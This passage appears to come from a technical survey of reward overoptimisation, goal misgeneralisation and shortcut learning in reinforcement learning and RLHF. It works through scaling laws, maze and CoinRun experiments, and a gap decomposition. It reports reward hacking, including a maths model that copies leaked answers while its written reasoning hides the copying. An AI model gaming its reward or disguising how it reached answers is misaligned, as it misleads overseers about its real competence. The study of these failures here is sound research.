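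Raychev and colleagues' results on policy size look different from those of Gao and colleagues in 2022. With judges that reasoned in writing before the verdict, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold rating near the end of a run of about 460 steps. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320 and the one with 8 billion at about step 130. These results don't clearly contradict the earlier ones, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence. If larger policies moved further in each step, they could peak earlier in training but at the same KL divergence. In the 2022 runs, though, the larger policy moved less per step.

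### Accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to the limit

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that developers could estimate the limit from the reward model's accuracy before reinforcement learning starts. Reward models with equal loss on the held-out comparisons seemed about equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data.

Later results are less encouraging. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, but others with lower losses did. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, yet judges that didn't reason trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge worked better as a trainer at 79.2% accuracy than after further training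 raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

We should be cautious about the comparison between the two kinds of judge, because the gold judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning and belonged to the same model family. When a different and much larger model compared the best outputs in two of the settings, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, a difference that chance can explain. But the loose connection between accuracy and usefulness is what we would expect from the argument about changing policies, because the fixed pairs were stories written by people, while during training the judges had to rank stories written by the policy.

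### No safe number of nats

The experiments give several reasons not to use a figure from one experiment, such as 7 nats, as the limit in another.

The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimisation under different methods. In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for gold reward to peak and then to decline. KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes of wording that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward.

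Even with one method, the limit varies between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a form of training that encourages varied output instead of penalising distance from the starting policy. Policies with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while one with 2.8 billion showed severe overoptimisation at similar KL divergence. *APLOT* (2025) compared reward models by best-of-n sampling, with a gold model of 27 billion parameters. On responses from a policy with 7 billion parameters, gold reward levelled off or fell beyond about 2 nats for several reward models, but it kept rising over the whole range for the one the paper proposes.

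The scale can also mislead. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling. Suppose a model can only answer 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the reward prefers 1. However many samples we draw, the KL divergence from the original model can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, the value when the selected answer is always 1, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely include duplicates. That assumption is reasonable for long answers, but less so for two-word answers to riddles.

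Noise in the preference data also matters. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 responses, they found the fall hard to see until they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, which is roughly how often human annotators disagree. The 2022 experiment used clean labels, so its results may be too optimistic for real preference data. A gold model also can't be used to detect errors that people themselves make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

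### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address the effect of data that the 2022 formulas left open. They ask how large a KL budget $K$ is worth using when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. Their answer is that the gain scales as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Up to a budget of about $\log M$ nats, more optimisation pays. Beyond that, the data cannot support any further gain.

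They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. The preference data compare $M$ pairs of responses. A policy sees the data and picks a relevant response, but must stay within $K$ nats of a base policy that picks without any knowledge of the rewards. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's average gain over $\mu$. The upper bound is

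$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof finds one ceiling from the KL budget and another from the data. For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory says that for any positive number $t$,

$$t\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(R - \mu)}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the base policy. Since the base policy ignores rewards, $R$ follows the original normal distribution and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is Mroueh's ceiling again.

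The $M$ comparisons in the data involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others is still $\mu$. The policy can gain only by choosing a response that appears in the data, and on average at most $2pM$ of those are relevant to the prompt. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the highest reward among these relevant responses exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$ over these responses, and the average of that total is at most $(1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$, as before, gives an average $Z$ of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$. The gain can't exceed the lower of the two ceilings.

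Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a constant factor of this bound. The policy compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which ranks them completely. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank about 775 responses. It then draws a random group of up to $e^K$ of the relevant responses and chooses the highest-ranked. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy.

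The data ceiling grows very slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling is $2.3\sigma$ and a budget above about 2.6 nats is useless. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the ceiling rises only to $4.2\sigma$ and the useful budget to 8.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues took gold scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and used proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

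For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. This is strong evidence that the peaks grow very slowly with $M$. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are almost linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better by a statistically significant margin. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% quoted in the paper's abstract, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

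The fits also don't show that the simplified model describes how reward models work. In the simplified model, comparisons are useful only for the responses that appear in them. The real proxies scored responses to prompts they had never seen, so all of their gain came from general patterns they had learned. The simplified model represents this kind of generalisation only through $p$, which nobody measured. Its formula also leaves out the size of the reward model, which mattered a good deal in the 2022 experiment. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, and the two gave nearly identical results.

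### Plateau or decline

Past the limit, gold reward falls back to zero and then turns negative in the 2022 formulas, while $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$ levels off.

The difference comes from the proxy. The proof by Aouad and colleagues uses an ideal one, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data. A response on which the data give no information gets the average score $\mu$, so optimisation does not favour it. With such a proxy, the expected proxy reward of any policy equals its expected gold reward, so raising one cannot lower the other. Extra budget is then wasted but harmless. A trained reward model can overrate unfamiliar responses, as in the tornado example, and then more optimisation lowers gold reward.

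Whether true reward declines under optimisation depends on which responses the proxy scores wrongly. In a simple case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it ranks responses perfectly and best-of-n sampling can't lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out conditions under which true reward rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then rises.

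Theoretical models can also predict a decline much worse than the one in the 2022 curves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar model of selection among many possible outcomes. They show that a sufficiently capable optimiser brings about a catastrophic outcome unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But however little information is available, some proxy improves on the status quo if optimisation pressure is low enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' law".

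Aouad and colleagues' data do not settle which shape is typical. They plot gold and proxy reward over the full range of best-of-n sampling for small proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but their fits use only the peak for each reward model, and they do not report the size of any fall after it. Their range also ends at 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats. By their formula, the proxies trained on the most data might only just have reached their limit there, so the proxies trained on the least are the best place to look for a decline.

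## How a policy learns a spurious pattern from correct rewards

A policy can fail at the real task even when every reward in its training was correct. Several strategies may earn the same reward on the training data, and the policy may learn one that relies on a spurious pattern. For the maths model, solving a problem and copying its identification number earned the same point, so the rewards did not favour solving.

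In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call such feedback underspecified rather than incorrect. When the rewards already equal the true reward, a perfect verifier would produce the same updates, so making the reward more accurate does not help.

### When the wrong strategy wins

A policy learns a spurious pattern from correct rewards only if the pattern predicts success in training and is easier to learn than the task. This also happens only if the training data lacks enough cases in which following the pattern and doing the task lead to different results.

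A pattern can be easier to learn because it shows up more often than the reward does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect keys in a maze and open chests with them, rewarding it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that concentrated on keys did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were just a display of its inventory.

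Other patterns are easier to learn because the network and its training algorithm favour them, a tendency called inductive bias. In another maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Nothing in the training rewards favoured colour over shape. Whether the agent failed depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow objects.

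A few cases that separate the pattern from the task may not be enough to prevent the failure. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere else. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible when the cheese is there and loses at most 1 point when it isn't, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible.

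Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the one that always goes to the corner. If, after training, the cheese is away from the corner in a share $\beta$ of mazes and the mouse loses more than $C$ points in each, its average reward is more than $\beta C$ below the best. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, the habit lowers the average reward by at most 0.02 points in training and by more than 0.72 afterwards. The theorem shows that training may end at such a policy, not that it will.

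Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. The threshold was the same in a version of the keys and chests game. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. These results assume that the reward is still correct in the separating levels, which the researchers note may not hold in practice.

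### Backgrounds that track progress

Observational overfitting occurs when an agent learns to link reward to irrelevant features of its observations. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied agents trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the character runs to the right and earns reward for the distance covered. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to an agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as clouds and textures that move backwards as the character moves forwards.

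Song and colleagues changed what the agents saw, because a map of influential pixels doesn't show whether those pixels did harm. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the usual training reward of 5,000. Since the game runs the same way each time, the scoreboard can reveal how far the character has progressed. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

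The scoreboard was probably a small part of the problem, since rewards on unseen levels stayed far below 5,000 even without it. The comparison is rough because the test runs began from various positions within the levels.

Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified control problem in which the agent sees the true state twice, once in a form that is the same in every level and once in a form that changes from level to level. A version with two numbers shows the difficulty. Let the true state be $s$ and the correct action $2s$. The agent sees $x = s$ and a second number $y$, which also equals $s$ in the training level. Its action is $w_1 x + w_2 y$, so in training

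$$\text{action} = (w_1 + w_2)\,s$$

and any two weights that add up to 2 are perfect. If we train by gradient descent on the squared error, both weights receive the same correction at every step, because $x$ and $y$ are equal. Starting from zero, they both end at 1. In a new level where $y = -s$, the action is then $s - s = 0$ instead of $2s$. Further training in the old level changes nothing, because the error there is already zero.

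Suppose instead that half the training levels have $y = s$ and half have $y = -s$. For $s = 1$, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2 + (w_1 - w_2 - 2)^2\right] = (w_1 - 2)^2 + w_2^2$$

which is lowest at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0$. The separating levels remove the ambiguity, and the correct action in the original level is the same as before.

Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of their control problem, gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the level. In longer versions, the loss on new levels grew with the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding layers to the policy reduced this loss, even though the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new. The network's inductive bias therefore affected the outcome even when the rewards and data were the same.

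### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents crossed the new levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

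Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new situation but its goal did not. An agent that got stuck or died at once would have failed for lack of skill. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Neither definition requires the network to contain an explicit goal, since the behaviour only has to look like a competent attempt at something else.

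Varying the coin's position during training reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agents learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

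Small variations don't always work so well. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a region around the corner. Wider regions helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. To measure how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so they may have responded to it slightly. Shah and colleagues found almost identical rewards with visible and invisible coins.

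Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent represents the coin internally. They trained a second policy, on levels with the coin in random places, to decide at each step whether to use the agent's action or an expert's. With the screen as input, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the agent's internal activations as input, it called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the second policy may have failed to find information that was there.

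The same rewards can also teach two parts of one system different patterns. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but all 114 times an agent reached it, the agent kept going right. So the actor had learned to move right, rather than to reach the positions the critic rated highly.

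An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, receiving a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. It learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When it was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it kept following and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

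These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. The agent that followed its partner is one exception, because its developers had trained it for another purpose. Shah and colleagues also considered InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting, but could not say with confidence whether this was the same failure. The people who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice.

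### Habits that the policy creates itself

The designers created the spurious pattern by putting the coin at the end of the level, but a policy can also create one through its own behaviour. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it chopped down almost all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The rewards were correct throughout, but the agent had not experienced a shortage of trees until it became skilled enough to cause one.

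In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe a less visible form of this problem, which they call policy confounding. In their main example, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then must travel to the far end of the maze and choose the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 point for the correct goal, loses 1 for the wrong goal, and loses 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour all the way.

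Early in training the agent moves roughly at random, so its location is unrelated to the signal. Then it learns the shortest routes, moving up immediately and following the upper path after a green signal, and taking the lower path after a purple one. From then on, an agent on the upper path must have seen green. It can forget the signal, choose the goal from its location alone, and still earn the full reward.

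Suppose the agent is on the path that matches the signal in a share $p$ of runs. Ignoring the step penalty, an agent that remembers the signal always reaches the correct goal and earns 1. An agent that relies on location is right with probability $p$, so it earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average. The benefit of remembering is therefore $2(1 - p)$, which shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

| Runs on the matching path | Reward when remembering | Reward from location alone | Benefit of remembering |
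|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the agent becomes better at choosing the path, it gets less reward for remembering the signal. Once it always takes that path, training no longer rewards remembering the signal, and further updates can overwrite what it learned earlier.

To test for this, Suau and colleagues added ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembered the signal could correct its course, but the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping. The ice took them only along routes that were already possible in the original maze, so they failed in a part of their training environment that they had stopped visiting.

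The problem isn't limited to memory. In a second maze, Diversion, the agent always sees both its column and its row. The best route never enters the bottom row, so the agent learns to ignore which row it is in. When Suau and colleagues blocked the usual route and forced the agent into the bottom row, its performance fell too.

### What longer training does

Optimisation pressure moved the policy towards responses that the reward model scored too highly in the overoptimisation experiments. In the T-Maze, it narrowed the policy to fewer and fewer routes, which removed the cases that would have exposed the spurious pattern. The return on the icy maze rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in the earlier experiments, but the T-Maze reward was correct on every run and the return in the original maze stayed high.

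Suau and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which experiences the agents learned from. The results above came from PPO, which learns only from runs of the current policy. The researchers compared it with DQN, which stores experiences and keeps learning from them. A DQN agent that stored 100,000 experiences still performed well on the icy maze long after it had found the best routes in the original one. An agent that stored only the latest 10,000 got worse on the ice, because nearly all its stored runs came from similar recent policies.

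Random actions also helped. A DQN agent with the small store did well on the ice if it kept acting randomly 10% of the time. PPO agents kept their performance when a random action replaced their own choice 20% of the time. But random actions were not enough in a third environment, Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Presumably a few random steps rarely bring an agent close to the door without the key.

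Longer training can help a little if the separating cases are frequent enough and do not depend on the policy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents for substantially longer in the maze with the cheese and the dish, the agents needed slightly fewer separating levels to learn the right goal. Without such levels, longer training cannot help, however accurate the reward.

Part of the algorithm may counteract the habit. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds this effect in the advantage, the reward minus the baseline. Suppose the policy's network distinguishes only locations. The baseline $V$ for a location is then an average over everything that happens there. If a particular combination of situation and action makes up a share $P$ of those events and earns $Q$, and the others earn $\tilde{Q}$ on average, then

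$$V = PQ + (1 - P)\tilde{Q}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q - V = (1 - P)(Q - \tilde{Q})$$

A combination that makes up 99% of events receives 1% of the difference as its advantage, and one that makes up 1% receives 99%. Common experiences therefore influence each update less, and rare exceptions more. In three small environments, agents trained with advantages coped when forced off their usual routes, while agents trained on $Q$ alone did not.

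The protection is only partial. PPO normally uses advantages too, but the PPO agents in the T-Maze still developed the habit. Suau reports that details such as the batch size and how the algorithm rescales advantages can make a large difference. An exception also has to occur before it can have an advantage.

### Correct numbers from superficial heuristics

Language models trained with verifiers can have the same problem. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle. In activity scheduling, the model must find the largest set of activities that don't overlap. In longest increasing subsequence, it must find the longest series of rising numbers in a list without changing their order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3.

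Each puzzle had only one best solution, so Alam and Rastogi could check both the final number and the exact list of items behind it. In the main runs, they trained the model with GRPO and rewarded only the number. For each test puzzle, they sampled 256 responses and took the most common answer.

On scheduling, training raised the share of puzzles for which the most common number was correct from 24% to about 68%, and the share for which the most common list was correct from 0.4% to about 34%. On subsequences, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only an answer. Its numbers became more reliable, but its lists remained poor. No puzzle had more than 16 items, so the numbers are small and a rough estimate can often be correct.

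A small bonus for keeping the reasoning format stopped the responses from shrinking but did not improve the reasoning. Nearly all responses then contained Python code, compared with 35.1% before training, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer.

Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's answers to the subsequence puzzles from simple features of the list, such as its length, its longest rising run and the results of crude search methods. Before training, these features explained none of the variation in the model's answers. After training, they explained between 74% and 87%, depending on the reward. This does not by itself show that the model learned heuristics, because the features also help to predict the true answer, so a model that solved every puzzle properly would be predictable from them too. The gap between correct numbers and correct lists is better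 evidence of heuristics.

The standard method for scheduling is to sort the activities by finishing time and then take each one that fits. Trained models often began with a list presented as sorted. For models rewarded for the exact solution, this list was fully correct only about 2% of the time, though their most common final schedule was right for about 72% of puzzles. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step does not reliably produce the schedule. But their test is strict, because one misplaced activity makes the whole list wrong, and a nearly sorted list can still lead to the right schedule.

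Rewarding the exact list also helped on subsequences: the share of puzzles where the model's most common list was correct rose from about 8% to 42%. The verifier that checked only numbers had made no errors. The stricter one required the exact list, so a good guess at the number no longer earned the reward. These results come from two artificial puzzles and mainly one fairly small model, and the gains on scheduling show that checking only the final answer does not always lead to a shortcut.

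In a further experiment, Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the correct sorting of activities. The model began to give the whole sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy on the puzzle fell to almost zero. They then switched back to rewarding the correct number. The model recovered if it had trained on sorting for 10 updates, but after 30 it failed to improve even on the training puzzles. The likely reason is that the model no longer produced correct answers, and in GRPO a group of responses that are all wrong contributes no gradient.

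## Splitting the gap between training reward and real performance

When a policy scores well in training and badly in use, reward-model degradation and spurious pattern learning may both have contributed. Developers can measure how much of the shortfall comes from each if they know the true reward on both the training inputs and new ones.

Let $D$ be the training inputs and $D'$ the inputs that the policy meets in use. Write $\hat{R}$ for the average proxy reward of the finished policy's responses and $R^*$ for their average true reward. Adding and subtracting $R^*(D)$ gives

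$$\hat{R}(D) - R^*(D') = \big[\hat{R}(D) - R^*(D)\big] + \big[R^*(D) - R^*(D')\big]$$

The first bracket is the scorer's error on the policy's own outputs, and the second is the policy's failure to maintain its performance on new inputs. The added term cancels for any policy and any rewards, so the identity always holds but can't explain anything.

Two hypothetical runs both end with a training reward of 0.90. In one, a coding model earns a point when its program passes a short list of tests. A thorough check shows that only 60% of its programs for the training problems and 55% of those for new problems are correct. In the other, a maths model reads leaked answers from identification numbers, as in the example at the start, except that this verifier also accepts a few wrong answers.

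| Run | Training reward | True reward, training inputs | True reward, new inputs | Whole gap | Scorer's error | Failure to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Better tests on the existing problems would reveal most of the coding model's gap. For the maths model, marking the training answers perfectly would reveal a gap of only 0.02, and the developers would need problems without the leak to find the rest.

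The subtraction makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale. Pass rates are on the same scale, but a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, then rescaled the proxies on held-out data. The shift sets the scorer's error to zero at the start, so any later error built up during training. They interpret the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy exploits the reward model.

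Either bracket can also be negative. For example, a verifier that rejects correct answers because of their format understates the true reward. If the training reward is 0.70 and the true reward is 0.80 on the training inputs and 0.70 on new ones, the gap is zero because the two brackets, −0.10 and +0.10, cancel.

The second bracket mixes two kinds of new input: unseen problems from the same source and problems of a different kind. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns the first kind. It splits the error in a measured reward into one part from having finitely many prompts and another from sampling finitely many responses to each, and the first part largely determines its bound. Such a bound could be valid for the maths model and still be no help, because new problems from the same source would also leak their answers.

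### Changing the inputs first

The identity replaces the scorer and then the inputs. We can also do it the other way round:

$$\hat{R}(D) - R^*(D') = \big[\hat{R}(D) - \hat{R}(D')\big] + \big[\hat{R}(D') - R^*(D')\big]$$

This needs the proxy reward on new inputs. Suppose the new coding problems come with thorough tests of their own, which pass exactly the correct programs:

| Scorer | Training problems | New problems |
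|---|---|---|
| Tests supplied with the problem | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full check of correctness | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Changing the scorer first attributes 0.30 of the 0.35 gap to the scorer and 0.05 to the inputs. Changing the inputs first attributes all 0.35 to the inputs, even though the policy and its programs are the same in both calculations. The two orders give the same split only if the scorer's error is equally large on both sets of problems.

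The forum essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* contains a version of each order. It first sorts competent but unwanted behaviour by the reward the original reward function would give it in the new environment. High reward means the designers specified the reward badly, and low reward means goal misgeneralisation. The coding model would fall under goal misgeneralisation because it scores poorly on the thorough tests. The essay then notes that the categories blur when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it.

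Its second proposal is to look for the cause of the misbehaviour. No training happens in the new environment, so only the training rewards and the policy's inductive biases influenced the policy, not the scores there. Looking for the cause seems to me more useful for repairing a training run, and it is a reason to change the scorer first.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a result for RLHF that is related to the identity. They bound the difference between the training objective, as measured on a sample, and the true objective by the sum of a sampling error, an error from the reward model, and an error from cutting off extreme values in the estimated KL penalty. They change the inputs first, moving from the sample to the full distribution of prompts, and then replace the reward model. But their new prompts come from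 the same distribution as the sampled ones, so no term in their sum corresponds to the maths model's 0.48.

Sampling error matters for small terms such as the coding model's 0.05. With no KL penalty, 1,000 fresh prompts and four responses to each, their bound on the error is about 0.07 at 95% confidence. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would lower it only to 0.047. The bound is conservative, since the ordinary standard error here is at most 0.016, but developers who want a precise split should add prompts rather than responses per prompt.

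For the reward model's error, Tang and colleagues use a short argument. Let $e = \hat{r} - r^*$ be the error on one response, and let $w$ be how many times more common that prompt and response are under the policy than in the preference data. The average error under the policy equals the average of $we$ over the preference data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[we]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^2]}$$

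The second square root is the reward model's typical error on its training distribution, and the first measures how much a change of policy can amplify that error.

Suppose flattering answers make up 1% of the preference data, and the reward model gives them 1 when they deserve 0 but scores everything else exactly. Its typical error is then $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1, which looks small. If the policy flatters in half its answers, $w$ is 50 for flattering answers and about 0.5 for the others. The amplification factor is 5.02, so the bound is 0.502. The actual error is 0.50, so the bound is almost exact here, even though this policy is only about 1.6 nats from the preference data.

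The amplification factor is at least $e^{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the policy's outputs from the preference data. With a typical error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 by the time $K$ reaches about 4.6 nats, and it then rules out nothing because both rewards lie between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues also show that the factor is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. So a reward model may become inaccurate because users ask questions unlike those in its data, even if the policy has hardly changed, and the same questions can also worsen the policy's failure to generalize.

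### What the true reward covers

The split of the maths run was based on the assumption that a correct answer deserves its point however the model got it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* instead treats leaked answers as a fault in the reward. It argues that a reward that only checks the final answer against the key is underspecified, because the true reward also requires the process to be complete and sound.

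Suppose that of the 88% of training answers that were correct, the model copied 48% and solved 40%. The new problems offer nothing to copy, so assume that it solved all of the 40% that it got right there. The two definitions then give:

| What earns the true reward | True reward, training inputs | True reward, new inputs | Scorer's error | Failure to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
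| A correct answer by sound reasoning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

The total gap is still 0.50, but it now falls under the other part of the split, even though nobody has retrained the model or examined any more answers. If lucky guesses among the new answers had made up 5% of the total, the stricter definition would also have widened the gap to 0.55.

Some shortcuts are not reward errors, even though designers could always ask for more. A reward computed from inputs and outputs can't separate two policies whose outputs are the same on every training input. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the end, so a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end make much the same moves. Both policies earn the same true reward for those moves, and the proxy reward already equals it, so the scorer makes no error. The policies behave differently only when someone moves the coin.

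To count that failure as a reward error, the designers would have to define the true reward over the network's internal activity. *Outer vs inner misalignment* mentions speculative proposals to train on rewards that depend on this activity. If they work, more failures would count as failures to penalise the right activity, which the essay presents as an advantage because reward errors are easier to see and fix.

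Leaked answers are a case in between. If the model writes that it took the answer from the identification number, a grader can withhold the point. But in the cases that *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* studies, the written reasoning looks plausible and hides the copying, so even a careful grader may award the point. Defining the true reward to include sound reasoning changes how the gap is split, but it doesn't provide a scorer that could enforce the definition.

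The paper covers both cases with one formal definition but tests for them differently. To find out whether a model relied on a leaked answer, the researchers put a wrong answer in the prompt and see whether the model now fails. To find out whether it exploited a faulty verifier, they score the same response with a sound verifier.

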